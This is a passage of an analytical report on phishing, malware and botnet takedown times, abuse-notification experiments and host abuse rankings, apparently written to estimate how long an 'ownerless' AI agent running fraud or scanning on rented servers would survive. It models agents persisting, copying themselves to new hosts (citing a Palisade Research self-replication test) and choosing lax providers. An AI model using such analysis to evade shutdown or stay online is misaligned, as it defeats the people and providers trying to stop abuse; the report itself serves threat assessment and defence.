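Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) collected addresses from the main blocklists in the second quarter of 2021 for *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, a report for the European Commission. Their system visited each address twelve times, first when a list added it, then after 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours, 24 hours and 48 hours, and then once a week. This schedule let them follow a very large number of addresses, but it shows only roughly when a site vanished. A site that vanished after 30 hours looks the same in the data as one that vanished after 45, and so do sites that vanished on day 3 and day 8.

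The study gives separate results for the 20 networks that hosted the most phishing. Seven of them are in the table.

| Network | Phishing domains | Median uptime | Mean uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asiatech | 1,933 | 0 | 3 hours |
| Hetzner | 1,633 | 0 | 12 hours |
| OVH | 802 | 30 minutes | 2 days 1 hour |
| Google | 211 | 6 hours | 3 days 15 hours |
| Amazon (one of its networks) | 392 | 12 hours | 2 days 12 hours |
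| DigitalOcean | 387 | 1 day | 3 days 5 hours |
| Unified Layer | 3,853 | 1 day | 3 days 9 hours |

A median of zero means that at least half the sites were offline by the second probe, five minutes after listing. Few abuse desks read email that fast, so the host or the criminal had probably taken many of these pages down before the listing, or the host was already acting on the same blocklist. Moore and Clayton excluded sites that were already offline when they first checked, so their 2007 median is higher than it would be under the EU study's method.

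At OVH, half the phishing sites were offline within about half an hour, but the mean time online was two days. Google's network shows a similar gap between median and mean, with longer times. Large providers evidently have a fast process for most phishing sites and a much slower one for the rest, and an unfamiliar complaint about an AI agent seems more likely to go through the slow one.

Bayer and colleagues also plotted how long 13,249 malware addresses from URLhaus stayed online, grouped by domain ending. Four days after listing, about 32% of the .net addresses and 47% of those under Brazil's .br were still online. The longest-lasting addresses were on country domains outside Europe.

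Free services often took down abusive sites faster than paid ones. The median phishing site on a free domain name from Freenom, which then gave away names under endings such as .tk, lasted an hour, compared with 12 hours under .com. Bayer and colleagues think the contract explains this. People who took a free name were only "users" without a licence to it, so Freenom could withdraw it without notice. Ngrok, which gives a program on a customer's own machine a public web address, cut off 99% of its abused addresses within an hour of listing.

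### Phishing sites and domains in 2025

Lee and colleagues took their phishing addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools reports from banks and security firms. The sites stayed online for a mean of 54 hours after detection and a median of 5.5 hours. The longest-lived site, which imitated Microsoft, stayed up for 38 days. Fake US Postal Service pages had a median of under two hours, and fake Facebook pages almost nine hours.

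The median lifetime of a phishing page has fallen by more than two thirds since 2007, while the mean has fallen only from 62 hours to 54. The studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the industry now removes ordinary phishing pages much faster and has made little progress on the ones that stay online longest.

Lee and colleagues examined how 90,356 of the phishing domains disappeared. In 67% of cases the domain name no longer led to any address, in 27% the server answered that the page didn't exist, and in 5% the server didn't respond in time. The machine behind a domain name may still be running after the name stops working.

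*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months, also mostly from the APWG. On average, a domain dropped out of the official lists of registered names 11.5 days (276 hours) after detection. Domains with a misspelled or altered brand name took 23 days. Lim and colleagues treat the 11.5 days as the time the phishing site stayed accessible, which is probably too long, because a page can be taken down while its name stays registered. The two studies share researchers and a main source of addresses, but the other study's figure is only 54 hours, largely because it timed pages instead of names.

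Domain names can also disappear far sooner. In *INFERMAL* (2025), phishing domains lasted about an hour on average whether or not the researchers had reported them.

### Botnet controllers that answer one probe in ten

Comparable lifetime figures from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find for malware servers, and harder for botnet controllers. One reason may be that a controller that doesn't respond isn't necessarily offline. *BotScan* (2026), a tool that finds live controllers by imitating infected devices, probed 38 small blocks of addresses every two days for 20 days. The median controller answered one probe in ten.

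That makes the usual stopping rules unreliable. If each probe has an independent one-in-ten chance of an answer, a live controller will fail to answer three in a row 73% of the time, and would be counted as dead under the rule that Lee and colleagues used for phishing pages. Ruling out a live controller with 95% confidence would take 29 unanswered probes in a row, or nearly two months at BotScan's pace. BotScan's results measure how often controllers respond and can't be converted into lifetimes.

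Anyone measuring an ownerless agent's uptime from outside would face the same difficulty. A phishing page has to respond to strangers to deceive them, but the scanning agent only needs to make outgoing connections, so its server can ignore every probe. An outsider would see that complaints had stopped but not whether the server was still running, which the provider would know.

### Why lifetimes range from an hour to months

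| What the researchers timed | Clock | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites, 2007 (Moore and Clayton) | Report to removal | 20 hours | 62 hours |
| Child abuse images, 2007 (Moore and Clayton) | Report to first removal | 12 days | 30 days |
| PayPal phishing campaigns (Oest and colleagues) | First to last victim | Not given here | 21 hours |
| Malware sites, 2018 (abuse.ch) | Complaint to removal | Not given | 3 days |
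| Phishing sites, 2025 study (Lee and colleagues) | Detection to disappearance | 5.5 hours | 54 hours |
| Phishing domains, 2025 study (Lim and colleagues) | Detection to loss of the name | Not given | 11.5 days |

Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet they stayed online more than ten times as long as phishing pages did in the same year. Moore and Clayton attribute the difference to who was complaining. A bank loses money every hour that a fake page is up, so it keeps pressing the host. The British hotline passed reports about foreign sites to organisations in the country concerned, which had less reason to hurry.

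Knowing about a phishing site matters at least as much as having a motive to remove it. In their 2008 study, Moore and Clayton also tracked phishing against one online company with two famous brands. Fake pages on free web hosting lasted 4.3 hours on average when the company knew about them and 114.7 hours when it didn't. CircleID (2008) reports that the same two researchers found that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the takedown company a bank had hired didn't know about them.

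Hacked sites and sites on accounts that criminals opened stayed online for similar lengths of time in the 2008 data, even though the host of a hacked site has to deal with an innocent customer. When the company knew about a fake page, it lasted 3.5 hours on a hacked machine and 4.3 hours on free web hosting. The remedy differs more. Bayer and colleagues judged that about 25% of phishing domains, 41% of malware domains and only 13% of botnet controller domains belonged to legitimate owners whose sites had been hacked. In those cases the host should delete the bad files and the registrar should leave the domain alone, because suspending it would punish the victim. If a criminal registered the domain and opened the hosting account, Bayer and colleagues recommend that both the host and the registrar act, since action by only one leaves part of the operation working.

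These studies timed how long pages, domain names and IP addresses stayed online, because those are visible from outside. None timed how long hosts took to close the accounts behind them, so a host that deleted a phishing page in an hour but kept the customer for another year would score very well.

### The closest matches to an ownerless agent

The fraud agent's copy of a bank login page would probably last hours or a few days, as other phishing pages do. But the host could delete the page, or the registrar could suspend the domain name, without stopping the agent. To remove the agent, the provider has to stop the server or close the account, and we can learn little from the phishing figures about how long that takes.

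*Lifting The Grey Curtain* (2021) studied Android apps made for fraud and similar crimes, which are closer to a shop that never ships anything than phishing pages are. It measured server lifetimes from the date an app was last packaged until its servers stopped responding. Most of the servers lasted between 30 and 150 days, and 8.3% lasted longer. The true lifetimes were longer, because the researchers chose a cautious end point. Measurements based on blocklists start much later, which explains part of the gap between these servers and phishing pages. The gap also fits the way abuse desks rank complaints, with fake bank pages well ahead of ordinary fraud.

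The closest match for the scanning agent is a malware server or botnet controller on a rented machine, because somebody has to switch off the machine rather than delete a page. The agent would probably stay online longer than URLhaus's averages of three to eight days. Many of URLhaus's sites were hacked websites spreading a program called Emotet, and the websites' owners had good reason to clean them up. Abuse desks also rank scanning below malware. A Spamhaus listing or the provider's own detection of scanning could shorten the time.

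Criminals often end a phishing campaign themselves after collecting passwords for a few hours, so some of the shortest uptimes come from sites that no company removed. An ownerless agent has nobody to shut it down. If its server kept working and its bills were still paid, it would run until a company acted. Phishing uptimes therefore probably understate how long it would survive, even if the same team handled similar complaints about both.

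Every figure in this section also describes abuse that somebody had already found. Lim and colleagues estimated the time before discovery by counting from a domain's registration to its first listing. The median was 16 days for domains that criminals had registered and 86 days for hacked ones. Those periods include time when the domain was idle or used legitimately, so they don't measure how long the abuse lasted, and they leave out sites that were never listed. An agent's total time online would be the time until somebody noticed it plus the time the provider then took to remove it, and published uptimes mostly cover the second part. Somebody might notice the scanning agent within a few hours, but the quiet agent might never be noticed.

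## Whether reports cause removal and whether removal lasts

Uptimes don't show who removed a page or why, so they can't show whether complaints cause removal. If a fake bank page disappears the day after a bank complains about it, the host may have acted on the complaint, or someone else may have removed the page.

To test whether reports cause removal, researchers need a control group of unreported sites. They collect a set of abusive sites, report a random selection and watch both groups. Because the selection is random, the groups should be alike apart from the reports. The unreported sites show how much abuse ends anyway, and any extra clean-up among the reported sites is the effect of reporting.

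In the experiments below, between 4% and 45% of the unreported cases had ended within a month. A campaign without a control group can therefore look more successful than it was. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) describes a campaign against servers that attackers could use to amplify flooding attacks. Its organisers sent lists of addresses to national response teams, data clearinghouses and equipment makers, and the number of exposed servers fell by 92% in three months. The campaign may have caused most of that drop, but nobody knows how many owners would have fixed their servers without it.

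### Detail and the sender's name

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, tested whether reporting websites that spread malware gets them cleaned up, using sites reported to the anti-malware group StopBadware over two months in autumn 2011. Some sites got a detailed notice describing the infection, some a minimal one and some none. After one day, 32% of the sites with detailed notices were clean, against 13% of those without a notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Minimal notices worked about as well as sending nothing, and a second notice from another source didn't help.

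*Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) compared 53 sites that got detailed notices with 45 that got none. With so few sites, the 17-point gap in clean-up rates after 16 days has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it could be due to chance. The 19-point gap after one day is larger than its margin of about 16 points. The evidence that detailed notices speed up clean-up is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lead to more clean-ups in the end.

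The accounting firm's technician would send something like the detailed notice, while a fraud victim who writes only that a shop is a scam would send something closer to the minimal one.

Çetin and colleagues tested whether it matters who sends the report. Between December 2014 and February 2015 they had a private feed of websites hacked by the Asprox botnet. Nobody else was reporting those sites, so the researchers' report was probably the first a host received. They reported 240 sites to both the host and the site's owner, and left 246 unreported. The reports were identical except for the sender's address and a link to clean-up advice. The senders were an individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology and StopBadware.

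The botnet changed its methods halfway through, so the results come in two waves. In the first, 35% of the unreported sites were clean after 16 days, compared with 65% to 81% of the reported ones. In the second, the botnet hid its malicious pages better, and the rates fell to 26% for unreported sites and 44% to 49% for reported ones. Çetin and colleagues attribute the drop to hosts having more trouble confirming the problem. A complaint about the fraud agent's shop would also be hard to confirm.

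The differences between the three senders were not statistically significant in either wave. This may not contradict the Dutch host's records, where the response depended heavily on who was complaining, because the experiment tested only the name on a single email from an address no abuse desk had seen before. It did not test the effect of a long record of accurate reports or the power to block a provider's mail. Çetin and colleagues say they are not claiming that reputation doesn't matter.

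Of their 240 notices to site owners, 173 bounced, but only one of the notices to hosts did. Reporting still raised the clean-up rate considerably, so most of the effect probably came through the hosts. This result is more relevant to ownerless agents because it suggests that a report can work when the reporter can't reach an owner, although some hosts may have contacted the owners at a billing address. Even where nobody replied to the report, 48% of the sites were clean after 16 days, so silence from a host didn't mean inaction.

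A report can also get something harmless removed. In the experiment on shared hosts, Canali and colleagues sent some false complaints as well as true ones. Çetin and colleagues write that three of the 22 companies suspended an account without real evidence.

### When reporting seems to make no difference

*INFERMAL*, a study of domains that criminals registered for phishing, found no benefit from reporting. The researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars and measured how long each domain kept working after it appeared on a blocklist. Reported domains lasted 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for unreported ones.

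The domains' average life of about an hour shows that somebody was acting quickly, which counts against the reading that registrars ignore reports. The domains came from three well-known phishing feeds, which registrars may subscribe to, and banks and security firms may also have complained about the same names. If so, the registrar would already have known what the researchers reported, and the experiment measured the effect of one more report. That effect can be zero even if the first report was essential. Vasek and Moore's second notice, which made no difference, fits this explanation. So does the Asprox experiment, where nobody else was reporting and the reports had a clear effect.

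*INFERMAL* also counted only domains taken offline within a month, which could hide a benefit of reporting or even make reporting look slightly harmful. If a report persuaded a registrar to remove a domain that would otherwise have stayed up all year, that domain would add a long lifetime to the reported group, while similar unreported domains would be left out of the comparison.

A complaint about an ownerless agent would matter less the more complaints had come before it. If Spamhaus has already listed the scanning agent's address, the accounting firm's email adds little. The fraud agent's host may receive few complaints, so the first well-documented one could decide whether the host removes the agent.

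### Asking for a removal or a repair

Some of the best-known notification experiments used vulnerability notices rather than abuse reports. A host can usually stop abuse alone by deleting a file or suspending a server, but fixing a vulnerability generally needs the person who runs the software.

Çetin and colleagues cite an experiment on Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Researchers notified the operators of some affected servers and initially did not notify the others. Of the notified operators, 39.5% patched their servers, compared with 26.8% of the rest.

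*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) compared email and post as ways to notify website operators of a problem. In June 2018 the researchers looked for German websites that were accidentally exposing technical information, such as a database backup or the server's settings. They collected contact details by hand, which is easier in Germany because the law requires websites to publish them. They then notified 1,055 operators by email or by post and did not notify another 304. A month later, 59% of those who got letters had fixed everything, compared with 40% of those who got emails and 4.3% of those who got nothing.

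Letters probably did better partly because more people read them. Among operators who replied or used the researchers' online checking tool, and so had clearly read the message, the figures were much closer, at 90.3% for letters and 85.3% for emails. Nine recipients phoned the university, although the letter gave no phone number, often saying they wanted to check that the letter was genuine. Maass and colleagues paid about €400 to send 500 letters and spent about five hours printing them and filling envelopes.

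A letter would be a cheap second step for a provider whose emails go unanswered. It might reach an executor, or a company's new manager, who has never seen the mailbox on the account. A letter returned marked "unknown" would also be useful. But these operators existed and published their addresses, so the 59% doesn't apply to accounts in invented names. People may also react differently to an accusation of abuse than to a vulnerability notice, which is a friendly message about a small repair.

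After a website is hacked, somebody has to delete the attacker's files and then close the security hole that let the attacker in. Li and colleagues studied 760,935 website hacking incidents that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Google sent a warning in every case, so the study had no control group, but the type of warning varied.

Of the sites that got only a warning label in Google's search results, 43.4% were eventually cleaned up. The rate was 54.6% where Google also showed visitors a browser warning and emailed the domain's registered contact, and between 77% and 82% where the owner had signed up for Google's website tools and got a direct message with examples of the malicious code. Owners who sign up may be more competent, so Li and colleagues compared registered owners who got no message with unregistered ones. After two weeks, the registered owners' cleanup rate was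 only about four percentage points higher, which suggests that the message itself caused most of the improvement.

The best results in both studies thus came from getting a clear message to somebody responsible, and an ownerless agent has no such person.

### Clean-ups that didn't last

Li and colleagues found that more than 12% of cleaned sites were hacked again within 30 days. The rate was 22.3% for sites used for scams and search-engine spam, and 6.0% for sites that infected visitors with malware. Of the sites hacked again within the month, more than a fifth of the scam and spam sites and a tenth of the malware sites were hacked again within a day. Among sites hacked repeatedly, 52.7% tended to take longer to recover each time and 36.1% tended to recover faster.

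Relapse was far more common in a recent experiment on PDF files. Attackers upload thousands of PDFs to other people's websites, whose good reputations help the files rank high in search results. The first page shows bait, such as an imitation of the "I'm not a robot" box, that links to a scam or malware. Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* that the average file stayed online for about five months.

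On 1 December 2022 the researchers took 799,930 of these files that had been online the day before, on 17,685 web addresses. They reported half the addresses and kept the other half as a control group. They selected 1,545 contacts, mostly at hosting companies and other network owners, successfully sent 1,522 emails, and followed up with reminders every ten days. At least 257 contacts were unreachable. After a month, 29.6% of the files in the reported group were gone, compared with 6.1% in the control group. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because a company with sites in both groups could have cleaned all of them after one report.

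But 97% of the notified sites later served clickbait PDFs that the researchers had not seen before. In some cases the attackers had uploaded new files, and in others the host had removed only part of the old batch. About 7% of the contacts deleted only the few examples in the email and ignored the full list attached to it. Another 21% removed even the files that turned up afterwards. The total number of new files on the notified sites kept growing.

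Stivala and colleagues conclude that most providers didn't fix the weakness that had let the attackers in, which was often an outdated or badly configured program for uploading files. In three replies, providers told the researchers that the customer seemed to have abandoned the website and couldn't be reached. These cases are the closest that any of these experiments came to an ownerless agent. With nobody there to update the software, the host's practical choice is between deleting the files repeatedly and switching off the site.

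| Target | Request | Clean or fixed when reported | Clean or fixed when unreported | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sites, 2011 (detailed notice) | Removal | 62% | 45% | 16 days |
| Sites hacked by Asprox, first wave | Removal | 65–81% | 35% | 16 days |
| Sites hacked by Asprox, second wave | Removal | 44–49% | 26% | 16 days |
| Clickbait PDFs, 2022 | Removal, with advice on repair | 29.6% | 6.1% | 30 days |
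| Servers with the Heartbleed flaw | Repair | 39.5% | 26.8% | 8 days |
| Exposed files on German websites, by email | Repair | 40% | 4.3% | About a month |
| Exposed files on German websites, by letter | Repair | 59% | 4.3% | About a month |

Reporting helped in every row, but a large share of the problems usually remained. Only the clickbait study also checked whether new abuse appeared on the sites it had notified.

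### How much of the time an operation stays online

The effect of takedowns depends partly on how quickly an operation returns. Suppose it stays online for U hours before each takedown and needs R hours to return on a new server or account. If this cycle repeats, the operation is online for U/(U + R) of the time.

| Hours online before takedown (U) | Hours needed to return (R) | Share of time online | Takedowns in 30 days |
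|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 98.6% | About 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 85.7% | About 103 |
| 72 | 48 | 60.0% | 6 |
| 6 | 48 | 11.1% | About 13 |

If an operation takes an hour to return after each takedown, a provider that cuts its takedown time from three days to six hours reduces the operation's time online only from 98.6% to 85.7%, and its abuse desk has to do about ten times as many takedowns. If returning takes two days, the same improvement cuts the time online from 60% to 11.1%.

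The share of time online depends only on the ratio of U to R, so making takedown 12 times faster has the same effect as making the return 12 times slower. In practice, takedown time is hard to reduce below about an hour, because somebody has to notice the abuse, write a report and get an answer. An automated return might take minutes. An operation that returns in five minutes would be online 92% of the time even if every takedown took only one hour.

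Each return may also require a payment, such as a deposit or a first month's rent. At $10 per return, an operation would spend about $100 a month at the slow provider (first row of the table) and about $1,030 at the fast one (second row). If it earns $500 a month, it could continue at the slow provider but would run out of money at the fast one. Fast takedown is therefore much more effective when returning costs money.

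### What the model assumes

The times in the formula must be means over many cycles. The 2025 phishing sites had a mean lifetime of 54 hours and a median of 5.5 hours. If they returned after one hour, the formula would put them online 98% of the time using the mean, but 85% using the median. U must also be measured from when the abuse starts, not from when somebody complains.

The model also assumes that the operation uses one server at a time. If it ran ten, each online 11.1% of the time and independently of the others, at least one would be up about 69% of the time. The model assumes that neither side learns, but a provider may recognise a returning customer and act sooner, while owners who have to clean up the same site repeatedly may get slower, as Li and colleagues found.

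For an ownerless agent, the formula's most doubtful assumption is that the operation always returns after a takedown. A criminal who loses a server can rent another, but an agent that existed only on the suspended server has nobody to restart it, so one takedown would end it no matter how quickly a new account could be opened. The formula applies only if the agent has a copy, or money and passwords, somewhere else.

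It is uncertain how long such an agent would take to copy itself to a new host. In the Palisade Research test, a model took just under an hour per copy, but the machines were deliberately easy to break into. Opening a paid account at a provider that checks its customers could take much longer, or fail.

The model isn't useful for the quiet agent. Nobody takes that agent down, so U never ends and the agent is always online, whatever R is.

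### Making it harder to come back

*INFERMAL* provides some evidence on making it harder or more expensive to return after removal, though for domain names, not servers. It counted the malicious domains for 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending and looked for features associated with high or low counts. Combinations with restrictions on who could register had 63% fewer malicious domains, and those where the registrar checked an email address or phone number before the purchase had 70% fewer. Letting customers' programs open accounts or register names automatically was associated with a fivefold increase, and each dollar of discount with 49% more. How quickly the registrar removed malicious domains made almost no difference.

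These are correlations, and registrars that check their customers may differ in other ways too. The researchers also compared malicious domains with ordinary ones to see which features deter criminals more than other customers. Here, restrictions lowered the odds that a domain was malicious by about 19%, a much smaller figure, and removal speed again had no significant effect.

Fast removal still protects people who would have visited a phishing page later. The weak result for removal speed concerns where criminals choose to register. Fast removal doesn't seem to persuade them to go elsewhere, perhaps because a phishing page can pay for itself within an hour.

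Stricter entry requirements sometimes push abusers to other providers. *INFERMAL* cites an earlier study of China's .cn domains, whose registry began to require more from people registering names and raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Spammers moved to other domain endings. If a single host made its accounts harder to open, abusers would probably move in the same way, and an agent it turned away could try another host. In the model, R is the time needed to get back online anywhere, so it depends on the easiest provider that will take the agent.

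## Comparing providers by the abuse they host

Some hosts attract far more abuse than others. Several organisations publish counts or rankings of abuse by network, which might show where an ownerless agent could most easily stay. Korczyński and Noroozian (2023) explain in *Security Reputation Metrics* why such comparisons are useful. Customers can easily compare hosts' prices but not how well the hosts keep criminals out, and most of the cost of crime on a host's servers falls on strangers. A host therefore has little reason to spend more on prevention unless somebody measures the difference.

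### From a count to a rate

The usual measure is an abuse rate, the number of bad addresses on a host's network for every 10,000 addresses it has. Suppose that in one quarter 500 of Host A's 5,000,000 addresses appear on blocklists, and 50 of Host B's 50,000. Host A has ten times as many bad addresses, but its rate is 1 per 10,000 (500 ÷ 5,000,000 × 10,000), while Host B's is 10 per 10,000 (50 ÷ 50,000 × 10,000).

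Anyone doing this calculation has to choose what to count, because one address can serve hundreds of websites. Between April and June 2026 the website builder Weebly had 6,100 malware records, all on three addresses, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's quarterly table *Malware Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)*. Weebly ranked eleventh among all networks by records but was far outside the top 20 by addresses. Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, counted each pairing of a domain name with an address, so ten bad sites on one address counted as ten. They were trying to answer a question from the Dutch police about which hosts in the country were the worst.

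Each incident then has to be matched to the right company. Every large network on the internet has a number that other networks use to route traffic to it, and abuse is easy to sort by that number. But Amazon has two numbers in the Center's malware table, so looking at only one row misses part of its abuse. Several companies can also share a number. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which many hosting providers shared a network number with seven others on average. Counting by number attributes abuse by all of these companies' customers to the largest company, including abuse by customers of its resellers. The registries' records of who holds each address are more precise but inconsistent, and the Dutch host Leaseweb appears in them under several names. Nobody keeps an official list of hosting companies, even for a single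 country.

Size is also hard to measure. Most rankings use the number of addresses a network announces, which is easy to look up but favours big companies, since they don't use all their addresses for hosting. Counting only the addresses that serve websites favours companies that put many sites on one address. Counting domain names treats those companies more fairly but leaves out servers with no website, where the scanning agent would probably run.

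### How much depends on the host

In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for botnet controllers. A leading news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the matter reached parliament. The Dutch Hosting Provider Association said it "disagrees vehemently", arguing that the Netherlands ranked high because it had a lot of servers, not because its hosts were careless. The argument is still relevant because the Netherlands ranked second in Spamhaus's country table for the first half of 2026.

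Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues tested how well this defence holds up. They matched 131,018 phishing domains from 2015 to 45,358 hosting companies. At least half of the companies hosted none of these domains, and the worst hosted 11,455. The researchers then predicted each company's count from four facts: how many addresses it held, how many of those served websites, how many domains it hosted, and what share of the domains sat on shared addresses. These facts describe a company's size and line of business and don't directly measure how carefully it is run, but together they explained 84% of the variation in phishing counts.

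Dividing abuse by the number of addresses corrects poorly for size. A model that used only the number of addresses explained just 22% of the variation in phishing. In that model, a company with ten times as many addresses had about 3.3 times as much phishing, whereas an abuse rate assumes that it should have ten times as much. In the example, Host A has 100 times as many addresses as Host B, so the model predicts that it has about 11 times as much abuse (3.3 × 3.3). It has 10 times as much, so by this model the two hosts are doing about equally well for their size, even though their rates are 1 and 10 per 10,000. The model is crude, but it suggests that simple rates make very large networks look better than they are.

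Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues then took 105 pairs of companies that were nearly identical on those four facts and collected more details by hand, including the price of the cheapest plan, the popularity of the hosted websites, the company's age and how many of its sites ran WordPress, a common website-building program that attackers often target. With differences between countries taken into account, these details explained 77% of the variation that the four facts had left unexplained. A company whose cheapest plan cost $50 a year more had about 30% less phishing. Companies whose sites were more popular, or that hosted more WordPress sites, had more phishing.

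Taken at face value, these results explain 84% of the variation and then 77% of the rest, which leaves less than 4% for all differences in hosts' security work, criminals' preferences and errors in the data. The 4% probably understates how much effort matters. Only 41 of the 105 pairs had complete data for the last step. Price may also partly measure effort, as Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues acknowledge, because a host that charges very little can't afford many staff. And the 84% comes from comparing tiny firms with giants, so two hosts of the same size can still differ considerably.

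The result may not carry over to ownerless agents, because an agent on its own rented account resembles a botnet controller more than a hacked website. Most phishing sites in 2015 were on hacked accounts, so the number at each host depended heavily on how many customers it had and how well they maintained their websites. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suspected that long-lived botnet controllers might be different, with a few bad hosts accounting for much of the problem.

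### New controllers and live ones

Spamhaus publishes two tables of botnet controllers every six months. One counts the controllers it saw for the first time on each network. Spamhaus treats a high number as a sign that the host, or one of its resellers, doesn't check new customers properly. The other counts live controllers, and a high number there suggests the host is slow to act on reports. The figures below come from the *Botnet Threat Update Jul - Dec 2025* and the *Botnet Threat Update Jan - Jun 2026*.

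| Network | New, early 2025 | New, late 2025 | New, early 2026 | Live, early 2025 | Live, late 2025 | Live, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 539 | 1,428 | 1,017 | 135 | 175 | 77 |
| Contabo | 215 | 346 | 374 | 43 | 85 | 14 |
| Amazon | 502 | 543 | 335 | 74 | 42 | 41 |
| Google | Not given | Outside top 20 | Outside top 20 | 34 | 20 | 22 |
| Alibaba | 1,291 | 1,502 | 588 | 277 | 150 | 71 |

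In late 2025 the number of live botnet controllers fell by 43% at Amazon and 41% at Google, while it rose by 30% at DigitalOcean and nearly doubled at Contabo, a German host known for cheap servers. In the Spamhaus blog post *Botnet Spotlight*, Arnold (2026) took the falls as a sign of better abuse handling, but expected criminals to move rather than give up. Arnold named Contabo, DigitalOcean and ColoCrossing, another American host, as likely destinations.

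Over the next six months, live controllers fell by 84% at Contabo and 56% at DigitalOcean, and ColoCrossing dropped out of the top 20. Some criminals may have moved to hosts that welcome them. Stark Industries, which Spamhaus calls a bulletproof host, entered the table of new controllers in second place with 931. But Spamhaus didn't trace individual criminals from one host to another, so the move is unconfirmed.

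The number of live controllers at a host depends on how many new ones arrive as well as how quickly the host removes them. If a host takes a week to remove each one and arrivals double, the live count doubles too, even though the host is working as fast as before. At DigitalOcean in late 2025, new controllers rose by 165% but live ones by only 30%, so the number of live controllers per 100 new ones fell from 25 in early 2025 to 12 in late 2025. DigitalOcean's abuse desk was therefore probably getting faster while its sign-up checks let more criminals in.

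At Contabo, the same ratio rose from 20 to 25 in late 2025, which fits a slightly slower response, and then fell to 4. Amazon's ratio rose from 8 to 12 in early 2026 because its live count barely changed while 38% fewer controllers arrived. Amazon had only about 40 live controllers, so a few long-lived ones could explain the rise. These ratios are rough because Spamhaus doesn't specify when it takes the live count, and controllers often don't respond to the probes that would show they are running.

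A host's figures can also change for reasons unrelated to the host. Spamhaus found 30% fewer new controllers worldwide in early 2026, so DigitalOcean's 29% fall was in line with the global trend. Part of the worldwide fall came from a 68% drop in controllers running Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals also use. Spamhaus couldn't tell whether police action or a change in criminals' habits was responsible.

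Spamhaus doesn't adjust either table for provider size. According to the Cybercrime Information Center, Amazon announces about 242 million addresses on its two networks and DigitalOcean about 3.1 million. In early 2026 DigitalOcean had about 3.3 new controllers per 10,000 addresses, compared with 0.014 at Amazon. Rates exaggerate such gaps, but DigitalOcean had three times as many new controllers as Amazon with about 1/78 as many addresses, so no plausible correction for size would make the two equal.

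### Phishing and malware tables for 2026

The Cybercrime Information Center publishes the number of addresses on each network beside its abuse counts, so readers can calculate malware rates. The last column of this table gives these rates for April to June 2026.

| Network | Addresses | Addresses with malware | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (both networks) | 242.0 million | 14,585 | 0.6 |
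| Microsoft | 82.1 million | 10,170 | 1.2 |
| Google | 65.0 million | 39,910 | 6.1 |
| OVH | 4.8 million | 3,422 | 7.1 |
| Hetzner | 3.2 million | 3,555 | 11.2 |
| DigitalOcean | 3.1 million | 36,271 | 116.2 |

Google has the most addresses with malware, but its rate is a nineteenth of DigitalOcean's. Comparing Hetzner with DigitalOcean is more informative, because DigitalOcean has almost the same number of addresses but ten times as much malware, so size can't explain the gap. Differences in customers, sign-up checks or where malware researchers look could all contribute, but the Center's counts don't separate them.

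The Cybercrime Information Center calculates phishing rates itself. Its *Phishing Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* ranks Cloudflare first by both count and rate from May to July 2026, with 380,272 attacks. Much of that phishing is presumably hosted on other companies' servers, with Cloudflare relaying the websites. Amazon ranked third by count, with 51,423 attacks, but had only 2.3 per 10,000 addresses, far outside the top 20 by rate.

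Very small networks can have misleadingly high rates. Weebly's 16,114 attacks on 2,048 addresses give it a rate of 78,682 per 10,000 addresses, or about eight attacks per address. The Center therefore leaves networks with fewer than 50,000 addresses out of its ranking by rate. This removes the most distorted results, but it also excludes some networks that deserve attention. Neon Core Network, with 768 addresses and 9,243 attacks, appears only in the ranking by count.

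Providers' rankings also change a lot from one quarter to the next. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* reports that phishing attacks hosted on Microsoft's network rose from 1,560 in February–April to 12,473 in May–July, and those on OVH's from 2,593 to 16,900, while those on Google's fell from 22,993 to 12,094. A few large campaigns probably moved, or the lists that the Center draws on began to cover something new, since Microsoft's sign-up checks are unlikely to have become eight times worse in three months. Anyone judging a host should look at several quarters.

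The German trade association eco publishes abuse figures without naming networks. Its *topDNS Report* (2026) covers web addresses that the testing company AV-TEST found to be malicious. In July 2026 there were 420,968, and 50 networks accounted for about 88% of them. A network operator can ask eco which of these addresses are on its own network, but a customer or journalist can't look them up. This may be because eco represents internet companies.

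eco's figures also show how much depends on the standard of proof. AV-TEST had 102,368 suspected phishing addresses in July but could verify only 3,392 of them, about 3%, by comparing screenshots with known phishing pages. Both numbers are defensible, and one is 30 times the other. The number of suspected addresses nearly doubled from June to July, while the number of verified ones rose by only 27%.

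### What the sources miss

Rankings depend on abuse feeds, whose publishers seldom explain in detail how they collect their data. Noroozian and colleagues combined eight feeds covering 2014, including lists from volunteers, security groups and the Dutch police. About 93% of the domain-address pairs appeared in only one feed, so the same host could look bad in one ranking and clean in another. Automatic collection also misses some types of abuse. A host that is strict about child abuse images may be lax about malware.

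Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues checked their results against a second list of phishing sites and found much the same pattern. Size and type of business explained 80% of the variation, compared with 84% for the first list. The relationship between size and abuse therefore seems more reliable than any individual company's place in a ranking.

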